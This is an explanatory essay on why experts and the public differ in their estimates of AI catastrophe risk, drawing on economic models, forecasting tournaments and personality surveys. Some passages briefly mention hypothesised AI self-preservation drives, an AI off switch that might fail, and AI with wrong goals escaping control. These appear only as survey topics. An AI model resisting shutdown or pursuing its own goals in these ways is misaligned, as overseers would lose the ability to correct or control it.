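$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\bar{u}$ is a constant that makes life better than death. For $\gamma = 1$ the last term becomes $\log c$. To get a feel for $\gamma$, imagine offering people an even chance of doubling their consumption. Someone with $\gamma = 1$ would risk losing up to half of it in return, someone with $\gamma = 2$ up to a third, and someone with $\gamma = 3$ about a quarter.

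If today's consumption is 1 and $\gamma = 1$, $v(c)$ is $6 + \log c$, which reaches 10 when $\log c$ is 4 and people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years of growth at 10%, and the total risk of extinction is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or 33%. With $\gamma = 2$, $v(c)$ is $7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when people are 57% richer. That takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. With $\gamma = 3$, the acceptable risk is 2%.

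The drop from 33% to 4% happens because extra consumption soon adds little to the utility of someone with $\gamma = 2$. In Jones's units, that person's utility is 6 today, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7.

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time chance of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

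| Risk aversion | AI raises growth to 10% | It also halves the death rate | AI brings infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Two people could agree that the chance of extinction is 10% and that AI would bring growth of 10% a year. The one with a $\gamma$ of about 1 should want to go ahead, while the one with a $\gamma$ of 2 should want a ban. If they also agree that AI would halve the death rate, both should want to go ahead. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk, so their value doesn't fall the way the value of extra consumption does.

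Beliefs about the size of the risk can also make differences in risk aversion irrelevant. If the annual risk in the first model is 2% instead of 1%, $g/\delta$ falls to 5, which is below 6, so nobody in the model should use the AI at all, whatever their $\gamma$. Jones calls both annual risks "completely made up", and the exercise is meant to show how much the answer changes between them.

$\gamma$ is a poor measure of boldness for two reasons. First, it describes both how much a person dislikes gambles and how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them, and someone who enjoys gambling may still see little point in being 55 times richer. Second, poorer people can favour faster AI without being any bolder. With $\gamma = 2$, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption. By Jones's formula, they should accept an annual extinction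 risk of up to 4%, compared with 1.7% for the average American.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider a wider range of scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* and reach similar conclusions. At realistic levels of risk aversion, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might give up transformative AI if the risk could not be eliminated. The result reverses only if extra consumption can raise utility without limit.

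### Unknown odds

Risk aversion applies when people know the odds, and nobody knows the odds of an AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, contrasts the risk of extinction by AI with car insurance. Insurers can count past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction by AI has no similar past cases.

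The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat unknown odds differently from known odds. In his example, two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A has 50 of each color, while the proportions in urn B are unknown. When drawing a red ball wins $100, most people choose to draw from urn A. When drawing a black ball wins the $100 instead, most people still choose urn A.

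No single belief about urn B can justify both choices. Preferring A when red wins implies a belief that fewer than half of the balls in B are red, while preferring A when black wins implies a belief that fewer than half are black. Risk aversion can't explain these choices either, since every draw pays either $100 or nothing, and anyone who prefers $100 to nothing should pick the urn with the better chance of winning.

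Worst-case thinking does explain it. Suppose a person believes that urn B has somewhere between 30 and 70 red balls, and judges each bet by the least favourable possibility. They then treat B as a 30% chance whether the winning colour is red or black, and prefer A's 50% both times. The two figures for B add up to 60%, so they can't both be the person's beliefs, and are instead weights the person uses to choose.

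An ambiguity-averse person therefore has a reason to prefer a world without advanced AI, where life tables give fairly reliable odds of dying at any age, even if their best guess of P(doom) is low. But the odds that AI will cure diseases are just as unknown, so the same person should discount that benefit too. Ambiguity aversion makes people wary of change in general, which is different from expecting AI to end in disaster.

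### The burden of proof

People can favour precaution without estimating the probability of harm. Two people may agree that nobody has shown AI to be either dangerous or safe, yet one concludes that companies may carry on and the other that they must stop. *Why They Disagree* lists "Is precaution premature — or already overdue?" among the questions that divide speakers in AI debates, and attributes the division partly to different standards of evidence. Some speakers dismissed stories of AI doom as speculation about unknown mechanisms, and thought it made no sense to give them a probability. A believer in precaution could accept that and still want companies to stop, because the mechanisms are unknown.

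The usual objection is that the rule assumes waiting is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) responds to calls for a halt by arguing that there is no "risk-free baseline", because 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes that a superintelligence might prevent. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

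In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy when $(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$, which means any risk below about 97%. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so Bostrom also tries a version in which later years count for less, with $\gamma = 0.26$. By a rough calculation, making this change to the simplest model lowers the limit only to about 93%. Risk aversion matters much less here than in Jones's model, because the benefit is extra life and the value of added years falls slowly.

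The calculation counts only people alive today, not the future generations that extinction would prevent. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk and calls the accelerationist position he finds in the paper "abhorrent". Bostrom and Häggström both take seriously the possibility that AI will cause extinction, but they disagree about policy.

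### How preferences might change the stated probability

In theory, caution would explain what people want done about AI but not what they believe about it. Real people may not follow the theory, though, and their preferences can affect the probabilities they report in several ways.

Fear is the most obvious reason risk-averse people might think human extinction more likely. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) note in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that people usually judge risks using experience, emotion and imagination. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so emotion and imagination can have more influence. Someone frightened by the prospect may picture it more vividly and then take the vividness as a sign that it is likely. If risk-averse people are also more easily frightened, their estimates will be higher, even though being risk-averse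 is no reason to think extinction more likely.

When the odds are unknown, people's attitudes to uncertainty may also affect the probabilities they report. Suppose someone thinks P(doom) could be anything from 0.1% to 20%, and plans for the worst. Asked for a single number, they may say 20%, because they act on that figure. Someone with the same information who takes the midpoint will say about 10%, so worst-case thinking only doubles the estimate in this example. To report the sceptics' 0.12%, someone with this information would have to give roughly the best case.

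Survey questions can also mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In everyday use, and in much research, "risk" covers both. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1% may disagree about whether people overstate "the risks" because one cares more about future generations. Field's survey statements that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned both have this problem. The professions hardly differed on the statement that self-preservation drives will emerge, which is only about likelihood.

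The statement about the off switch is worded as a factual claim that we can *always* turn off AIs that misbehave. A cautious respondent who thinks the switch would work 99 times out of 100 might well disagree, while a relaxed one with the same belief might agree. Safety researchers rejected this statement more firmly than any other, which could partly reflect a difference in how much certainty people demand.

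When asked separately, members of the public can at least give different answers about how likely a risk is and how likely it must be to take priority. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans how likely human extinction is this century from any cause, and how likely it would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. For 71% of respondents, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate.

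In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it barely changed how much priority respondents gave extinction over current issues such as healthcare and education (0.64, compared with 0.54 for the rest, on a scale from −3 to 3). So knowing both the probability a person gives and their threshold may not be enough to predict what they want done.

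### Evidence on cautious people and AI

The largest study of risk attitudes and AI is about jobs. Beatrice Magistro and colleagues published *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians through an opt-in online panel in November 2023, according to *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* in The Brighter Side of News. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38.

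Magistro and colleagues measured risk aversion by offering a hypothetical choice between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000, and counted anyone who took the sure payment as risk-averse (Northeastern Global News, *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men*). They conclude that women see AI as riskier than men do because women are more risk-averse on average and because AI threatens women's jobs more. Job exposure can't fully explain the gap, since women saw AI as riskier than men did whether it was likely to complement their jobs or automate them (Fortune, 2026).

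The gap between men's and women's answers is small. If answers had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, which is a guess, sex would correlate with them at about .10 and explain 1% of the variance. The small gap doesn't limit how strongly risk aversion itself correlates with scepticism, because people of the same sex also differ in how cautious they are.

An experiment in the same survey gets closer to separating preference from belief. The researchers told respondents how likely AI was to create more jobs than it destroyed, then asked whether they supported companies adopting it. When the job gains were certain, men and women gave similar answers. As the probability fell, women's support fell faster. Different expectations can't easily explain this, because the researchers supplied the odds. The gap could still reflect higher stakes as well as greater risk aversion, since a woman who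 would lose more from the same job losses has reason to react more strongly.

This evidence covers economic worry but not belief in catastrophe, since none of the questions concerned extinction, loss of control or the goals of AI systems. Respondents were also members of the public, so the result can't explain why AI researchers disagree with one another.

Evidence on attitudes to uncertainty is also indirect. In *From Locus of Control to Fear*, Kerbage, Akkari and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,849 young adults in Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Morocco and Palestine, recruited through social networks in July 2023. Participants completed a scale of intolerance of uncertainty, with items such as finding it stressful not to know what will happen, and rated how much they feared things like robots that make their own decisions. This fear correlated with anxiety about the future at .24 (6% of the variance)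 and with a tendency to freeze when things are unclear at .20 (4%). Participants reported how anxious they felt on both scales, so part of the link may be general anxiousness, or neuroticism, which is closer to a sense that the world is dangerous than to an attitude to gambles.

Intolerance of uncertainty also seems to differ from ambiguity aversion. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* describes a laboratory study in which about 50 people chose between lotteries with known and unknown odds. Those who scored higher on intolerance of uncertainty picked the unknown odds slightly more often (r = .29 when there was no threat of electric shock), and their scores did not correlate with the ambiguity attitudes that the researchers estimated from a model of their choices. Threatening people with a shock did not change those attitudes.

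A study of beliefs about the end of the world is closer in subject but not in what it measured. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, each participant read about one type of global hazard, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI, and reported how severe they thought it was and how far they would tolerate its effects. Tolerance of one hazard is a judgment about that hazard rather than a general willingness to take risks.

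No published study appears to have measured attitudes to risk or ambiguity among experts or the public and compared them with P(doom). Such a study would have to give the same people a lottery choice, a choice between Ellsberg's urns, and questions about their P(doom) and how much risk of extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI. If people reason as the standard theory recommends, their lottery choices should predict the risk they would accept but not their P(doom). If lottery choices also predicted P(doom), that would be the first direct sign that caution affects what people believe about AI as well as what they want done about it.

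## People differ in how dangerous they take the world to be

A threat outlook is a person's general expectation of how dangerous the world is. It differs from an attitude to risk, which determines which gambles a person accepts, so someone can enjoy gambling and still expect most things to end badly. If worry about AI is one expression of a threat outlook, people who worry about AI will also tend to worry about war, disease and crime.

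The view fits all four cruxes. Nobody knows what goals an advanced AI would have, whether an off switch would work, or how well governments would respond, so people rely on their sense of how things usually turn out. Someone who sees the world as hostile will expect strange goals, an off switch that fails and a poor government response, while someone who sees it as safe will expect the opposite. New facts about AI would do little to change either person's mind, because they formed their expectations before they thought about AI. Temperament may partly explain why people differ in this way, and the most likely trait is neuroticism, or general anxiousness.

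If a threat outlook explains high estimates of AI risk, people who give those estimates should also give high estimates of unrelated dangers. Explanations based on trust in long arguments predict this less clearly, since such trust should matter most where theory and precedent disagree, as they do about AI.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The best evidence from forecasters comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which the adversarial collaboration later drew its sceptics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease.

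Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words by Karger's estimate. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

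Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, but each person had to answer only a random selection of the 45 shorter-range questions. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives median forecasts for 2100. In the rows about a single danger, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
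|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |

The table has no row for disease because the main tournament did not ask about extinction caused by pathogens. Its funders feared that the answers might spread dangerous information, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an online analysis of the results.

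The two groups differed far more on AI than on nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was almost the same for both risks. The simpler explanation is career choice. People who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to study it for a living, and the same is true of AI, so specialists would be more worried than generalists about their own subject even if nobody had a general outlook on how dangerous the world is. The similar ratios are also what we would expect if one group saw the world as several times more dangerous than the other did.

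A better test is to compare each person's answers on different subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that predictions about risk were "highly correlated across topics". Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. We would expect this pattern if people differ in how dangerous they take the world to be. However, the announcement doesn't give the size of the correlation, and "highly correlated" could describe anything from about .5 to .9, or from a quarter to four fifths of the variance shared.

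Pooling the two groups could also account for part of the correlation. Suppose experts were one standard deviation more worried than superforecasters about both AI and nuclear war, but the two worries were unrelated within each group. By a rough calculation, combining 89 experts with 80 superforecasters would still produce a correlation of about .20. That is not high, but pooling would make the overall correlation higher than the correlation within the groups.

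Another result from the tournament fits a threat outlook. Karger told Rodriguez that the institute compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their short-range forecasts, such as how much companies would spend on training AI. The two groups disagreed about what AI would eventually do to the world. If worry came mainly from knowing different facts about the technology, they should also have expected different things in the next few years. Still, experts and superforecasters differed on some longer-range questions about AI itself. Experts gave a 25% chance that annual world economic growth would exceed 15% at some point before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

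#### Predicting what others think

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Worried people may have poorer judgment, or they may think their outlook is more common than it is. In their journal article on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were. The researchers think people look for evidence that supports their own views, and do so more freely on distant questions, where they are less likely to be embarrassed.

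But the result could also arise without any difference in judgment or bias. Suppose five forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and each assumes that the typical participant agrees with them. The median is 1%, so their guesses are off by 0.9, 0.5, 0, 4 and 19 percentage points. The two most worried forecasters look by far the worst at judging other people's views, although all five used the same method. This happens whenever most estimates are low and a few are very high, because an estimate can be at most 1 percentage point below a median of 1% but up to 99 points above it.

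The institute rewarded this skill partly to find out whether it predicts accuracy about the distant future. Nobody can check that yet, and forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was almost unrelated to their forecasts of long-term risk.

### Other reasons for estimates to rise together

The correlation across topics could have several causes besides a threat outlook.

Karger suggests that people's views on different risks may go together because of beliefs about "how fragile or resilient the world is", or about whether regulation generally works. His favourite test case is the Cold War. Some people think the world came close to nuclear catastrophe, while others think it was never very likely. Someone who has read about the near misses and concluded that governments handle dangerous technology badly has a good reason to expect them to mishandle engineered viruses and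 AI too. This person has reasoned from one risk to another through a general belief about governments, so they could be quite relaxed about dangers that governments have no part in.

The dangers themselves may also be connected. Karger points out that AI could make it easier to create biological weapons and that a major war could speed up investment in AI. Anyone who accepts the point about weapons and expects powerful AI soon should raise their estimate of biological risk, whatever their temperament.

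A third possibility is that people learned about all of these dangers in the same place. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible, has long grouped AI, pandemics and nuclear war together as risks to humanity. About 42% of the experts in the tournament had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

A last possibility is that people differ in which numbers they are used to writing down. Someone who thinks in whole percentages may write 1% for anything that seems very unlikely, while someone used to lottery odds may write one in a million. If people do this for every question, their estimates of AI risk and nuclear risk will correlate even if they don't differ in how likely either risk seems to them.

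A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Write each forecast on a logarithmic scale as

$$\log p_{ik} = m_k + h_i + e_{ik}$$

where $m_k$ is the typical answer for danger $k$, $h_i$ is person $i$'s habit of writing large or small numbers, and $e_{ik}$ is that person's opinion about that danger in particular. If the three parts are independent, the correlation between two dangers is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(h)}{\operatorname{Var}(h) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

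If habits and particular opinions each typically shift a forecast by a factor of ten, their variances are equal and the correlation between forecasts is .5. A tendency to see the world as dangerous would affect forecasts in the same way as habits, so the correlation alone can't show which of the two is responsible.

There is good reason to take people's habits with numbers seriously. In a discussion beneath the announcement, a reader pointed out that asking for odds instead of percentages in the institute's survey of the public lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it would be smaller in the tournament because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to both formats. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the eightfold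 gap between experts and superforecasters on AI.

Three of these explanations make different predictions about dangers that people don't control and about good news.

| Source of a person's high estimates | AI, nuclear war, engineered disease | Asteroids and volcanoes | Unlikely good news, such as a cure for ageing by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat outlook | Higher | Higher | No higher |
| Belief that governments handle dangers badly | Higher | Little effect | No higher |
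| Habit of writing large numbers | Higher | Higher | Higher |

In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%. The experts were willing to give such a small number, which counts against the idea that they gave higher estimates for AI and nuclear war just because they were used to larger numbers. Their low estimate also fits the belief about governments better than it fits a threat outlook, since safety from asteroids doesn't depend on whether governments can be trusted.

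But asteroid risk is easier to estimate because scientists have a record of impacts over millions of years, so a forecaster who looks it up doesn't need to rely on a threat outlook. Even if two groups have the same median, individuals within them who give higher estimates for asteroids may also give higher estimates for AI. The test in the last column is still missing, and it would require asking the same forecasters about unlikely good news.

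### Beliefs about the end of the world

*End of world beliefs are common* (Matthew Billet and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom said the world would end in their lifetime. The survey used a questionnaire developed in six pilot studies with 2,079 participants.

The questionnaire measures five things, listed in UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary from the university where Billet did the research:

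- how soon the end will come
- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person has over it
- whether it will be good or bad

Each participant then gave the severity and tolerance ratings described earlier for one of five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological, which included AI). People who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action to prevent it. Those who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention.

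These results suggest that people's general picture of the future affects how they judge quite different dangers, and that this picture has several parts. Two people may both expect the world to end within 20 years, but one may dread a man-made disaster while the other looks forward to a divine plan. A single scale from "safe" to "dangerous" would put them together even though they would disagree about what to do. The beliefs also varied a good deal between the religious groups in the survey, which included Evangelical Protestants, Muslims, Jews and people with no religion. Billet thinks culture shapes these beliefs, so the disposition may be learned from a person's community rather than a matter of temperament.

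The study has two weaknesses as evidence for a threat outlook. First, some of the questions overlap with what they are supposed to predict. Someone already convinced that AI or climate change will kill everyone will say that the end is near and that humans will cause it. In that case, the specific worry has produced the general belief rather than the other way around. Second, each participant judged only one kind of risk, so the researchers could show that end-of-world beliefs go with concern about each kind, but not that the people most worried about AI were also the most worried about nuclear war. The university describes the beliefs as strongly linked to how people see global risks, but does not say how much of the variance in judgments of AI the beliefs explain.

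### Personality and attitudes to AI

If temperament partly shapes how dangerous people think the world is, personality tests should predict what they think of AI. Several research teams have tested this, mostly in the general public or among students.

Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, surveyed 298 Americans through Amazon's crowdwork platform. They measured attitudes to AI on a 12-item scale, along with the Big Five personality traits, the Dark Triad (manipulativeness, callous impulsiveness and narcissism) and conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe that powerful groups act in secret.

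Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 253 students in Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu for *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality traits*. Their questionnaire was the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, which is widely used and gives separate scores for positive and negative statements about AI.

The table shows how each trait correlates with attitudes to AI. In all three columns, a positive number means that people with more of the trait view AI *more favourably*. Correlations between about −.12 and .12 could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

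| Trait | Americans: overall attitude | Chinese students: positive statements | Chinese students: negative statements, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .14 | .37 | .25 |
| Conscientiousness | .08 | −.21 | .00 |
| Extraversion | .04 | −.03 | .01 |
| Agreeableness | .22 | .19 | .33 |
| Neuroticism | −.07 | −.04 | −.26 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −.22 | not measured | not measured |

#### Which way the scale runs

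In the last column, a higher score means less worry about the drawbacks of AI. The Chinese version of the scale gives students 1 point for strongly agreeing with a negative statement, such as that AI is sinister, and 5 points for strongly disagreeing. The correlation of −.26 with neuroticism therefore means that anxious students tended to be less tolerant of AI's shortcomings. The abstract by Qi and colleagues can give the opposite impression, because it reports that neuroticism goes with lower scores for "negative attitudes".

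The students averaged 2.50 on the positive statements and 3.27 on the negative ones, on a scale where 3 is neutral. Because the negative statements are reverse-scored, the students were slightly unenthusiastic about AI's benefits and slightly relaxed about its drawbacks. A reader who missed the reversal would also wrongly conclude from these averages that the students disliked AI.

Other teams score the same questionnaire in the opposite direction. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, gave a Hungarian version to 704 people at regional universities, four fifths of them women. They describe answers running from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), mention no reversal, and interpret a high score on the negative statements as a more negative attitude. So a positive correlation in Hungary and a negative one in China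 can mean the same thing. Averaging a correlation of .26 from one study with −.26 from the other, without checking the scoring, would give zero and hide a real link.

Stein and colleagues avoid the problem by reversing the negative items and combining all 12 into one score, so a high score means a favourable view of AI. Billet's team measure perceived risk, where a high score means more worry.

Reversing the negative items also helps detect a habit of agreeing with every statement, which would raise a person's score on the positive items and lower it on the reversed ones. Among the Chinese students, agreeableness goes with higher scores on both, so the more agreeable students did think better of AI and weren't just saying yes.

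#### What the correlations add up to

Neuroticism predicts attitudes to AI only weakly, though it should matter most if worry about AI comes from a fearful temperament. It explains about half a percent of the variance in attitudes among the Americans, and about 7% of the variance in how the Chinese students felt about AI's drawbacks. Correcting for measurement error would raise the American figure only slightly, since the questionnaires for neuroticism and for attitudes to AI both had a reliability of about .9, where 1 is perfect.

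Evidence from other samples is also mixed. In Hungary, people who were frightened by their own symptoms of anxiety had more negative attitudes to AI, and so did people with suspicious or magical ways of thinking. But how often people used AI was the best predictor of both positive and negative attitudes. Rózsa and colleagues also cite earlier work with another scale that found a link between acceptance of AI and both openness and agreeableness in China but not in Germany.

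The American survey *P(doom) versus AI optimism* comes closest to the subject of catastrophe. Its questions covered whether AI is very bad, will take over the world, and will replace people. Most respondents disagreed with the gloomiest statements. People who were more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely tended to think better of AI's effects on society, as we would expect if people who see the world as dangerous think worse of AI. But "P(doom)" in this survey means an extreme negative attitude, not a person's own probability of catastrophe.

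The link with conspiracy mentality is as strong as any in the American sample, though it explains only about 5% of the variance. It could reflect a sense that the world is dangerous, but Stein and colleagues describe conspiracy mentality as closely related to distrust of people, institutions and political systems. One item used to measure it is that many important things happen that the public never hears about. People who think this way may be more suspicious of the companies and governments behind AI than of the technology. Conspiracy mentality correlated with neuroticism at only .15 in the same sample, so the two are mostly separate.

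Under the one-factor model, these traits could contribute only a little to the pattern among beliefs. If neuroticism affected two beliefs about AI as strongly as it affected the Chinese students' view of AI's drawbacks, the two beliefs would correlate at .26 × .26, or about .07. Combining traits raises the correlation, but not enough to explain the pattern. Age, sex and all nine traits together explain about 14% of the variance among the Americans, by a calculation from the published test statistics. If exactly the same combination affected two beliefs this strongly, it would produce a correlation of .14. The best combination of traits explained 26% of the variance in the students' feelings about AI's drawbacks, which would allow a correlation of .26. That figure is probably too high, because Qi and colleagues used the data to choose which traits to include.

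A threat outlook could still matter more than this. The Big Five questionnaires ask whether people are tense, talkative or considerate, not how dangerous they think the world is. A calm person can believe, after studying history, that civilisation is fragile. The attitude scales don't measure a threat outlook either, because they ask about AI in general. Someone who finds a chatbot useful and likes what it can do would get a favourable score, even if they also think its successors could kill everyone.

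### What is known about the personalities of experts

None of these personality studies sampled people who build or study AI. Neither the tournament's announcement nor the account of the later adversarial collaboration includes personality scores for the participants. The idea that sceptics are more conscientious is based only on their punctuality.

Of the experts who signed up for the tournament, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A reader who commented on the tournament's announcement argued that superforecasters already saw forecasting as something they do in their free time, while experts had to make an odd decision to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. The reader concluded that the experts who stayed were probably high in openness, which might also have made them receptive to arguments that AI could cause human extinction. The reader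 also guessed that people worried about AI would be higher in neuroticism, since that trait may amount to a strong prior belief that the world is dangerous. The reader proposed giving a Big Five test to everyone in the tournament and to a third group, academics who work on unrelated subjects.

The dropout rates only weakly support this. Participants gave more ordinary reasons for losing interest, such as how long the questions took, how slowly feedback arrived and how little contact they had with anonymous teammates. An expert with a demanding job would mind these problems more than a practised forecaster would.

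The conjecture about openness also conflicts with evidence from the public. In the American and Chinese samples, open people had a more favourable view of AI. Both can be true if openness makes people receptive to whatever new ideas they meet. The public mostly meets new products, which open people may enjoy trying, while the experts in the tournament met arguments about extinction. But then openness alone would not make people more or less worried, and it would be closer to trust in arguments than to a sense that the world is dangerous.

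## People differ in their faith in technology and in institutions

Some people are calm about AI because they have faith in technology, and others because they trust the institutions in charge of it. Technology optimism is the expectation that new technology does more good than harm. Trust in institutions is the expectation that governments, companies and scientists will notice problems and fix them in time. A person can have one without the other. An engineer may love new inventions and think regulators are useless, while a retired safety inspector may dislike most gadgets but feel sure that regulators will keep them safe.

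Researchers sometimes mix faith in technology with trust in institutions as well. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, measured "trust in science" by asking whether science lets us overcome almost any problem or replaces old problems with new ones. These questions come closer to measuring technology optimism, since a person can think scientists are honest and competent and still expect their discoveries to cause trouble. An earlier "techno-skepticism" scale that they cite has the opposite problem, because it included the statement that new technologies are more about making profits than improving lives. Someone may agree with that because they distrust companies, whatever they think of the technology.

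### What each kind of faith would change

Technology optimists can point to railways, vaccines and test-tube babies, which people feared but which did far more good than harm. Engineers made flying safe largely by learning from crashes, though nobody knew in advance how they would do it. So an optimist who has no idea how to solve the problem of AI having the wrong goals can still expect someone to solve it.

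This record is poor evidence about the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to look back on a technology that had killed everyone. It is better evidence about smaller disasters. If inventions often escaped control, some should have killed hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone. People can also learn from crashes only if they survive the first serious one, and people worried about AI doubt that they would survive its first.

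People who trust institutions rely on other examples. Two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals causing it. People with this trust can think that AI is dangerous by nature and still have a low P(doom), because they expect companies to test their systems, scientists to publish what they find and governments to step in. Three participants in the adversarial collaboration also lowered their estimates because public and official attention to the risk was growing.

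The two kinds of faith therefore lead to different answers about AI.

| Question | Technology optimist | Person who trusts institutions |
|---|---|---|
| How soon will advanced AI arrive? | Soon, because progress is fast | No particular view |
| Will it develop dangerous goals? | Probably not, and engineers can fix them | Perhaps, but its developers will notice |
| Will people heed warnings? | Less important, since the technology will improve anyway | Yes |
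| Is a pause needed? | No, because delay has costs too | No if they trust companies, perhaps if they trust governments |

The row on timing counts against technology optimism as an explanation of why the beliefs go together. If optimism loads .4 on expecting advanced AI soon and −.5 on expecting it to escape control, the one-factor model implies a correlation of −.20 between those beliefs, but they tend to be positively correlated. Optimism could still help explain why beliefs about goals, the off switch and a pause go together.

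Trust in institutions has a narrower effect, mainly on answers to the question about warnings. It could also affect answers to the other questions if people rely on institutions for information about AI, but the effect would then depend on what the institutions tell them.

### How well technology optimism predicts concern

Palm and colleagues surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they worried about eight possible outcomes, including election fakes, phone scams and robots that become conscious. The survey also measured their faith that science overcomes problems on a seven-point scale. Among people similar in sex, education, income, religiosity, party and use of AI, each extra point of faith went with 0.17 points less worry. Similar people at opposite ends of the faith scale would therefore differ by about one point of worry.

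That is a correlation of about −.16, or 3% of the variance, by a rough calculation from the published standard errors. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors (2025)*, a review of research on public attitudes, also links interest in science and technology to more positive views of AI. Neither result concerns catastrophe. The eight outcomes did not include extinction or loss of control, and the closest was conscious robots.

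A single scale from optimism to pessimism also leaves out people who expect both much good and much harm. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and 34.9% agreed that it will make life worse. But 69.5% agreed that it will have harmful unintended outcomes, so at least 14.9% expected both a better life and unintended harm. These people would have had to choose a side or answer in the middle on the scale that Palm and colleagues used.

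### The AIMS survey

The most detailed evidence on trust comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran from May to July 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults, whom the survey team had recruited to match the census. They distinguished three kinds of trust:

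- Trust in governments combined a question on trusting governments as a part of AI systems with two on whether governments have the power to regulate AI.
- Trust in companies combined a similar question on trusting companies with two about AI's creators. One asked whether they put safety over profits, and the other whether they can control all current and future versions of an AI.
- Trust in AI was the average trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

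They also measured perceived risk as the average agreement with four statements. One was that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and the others were that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations.

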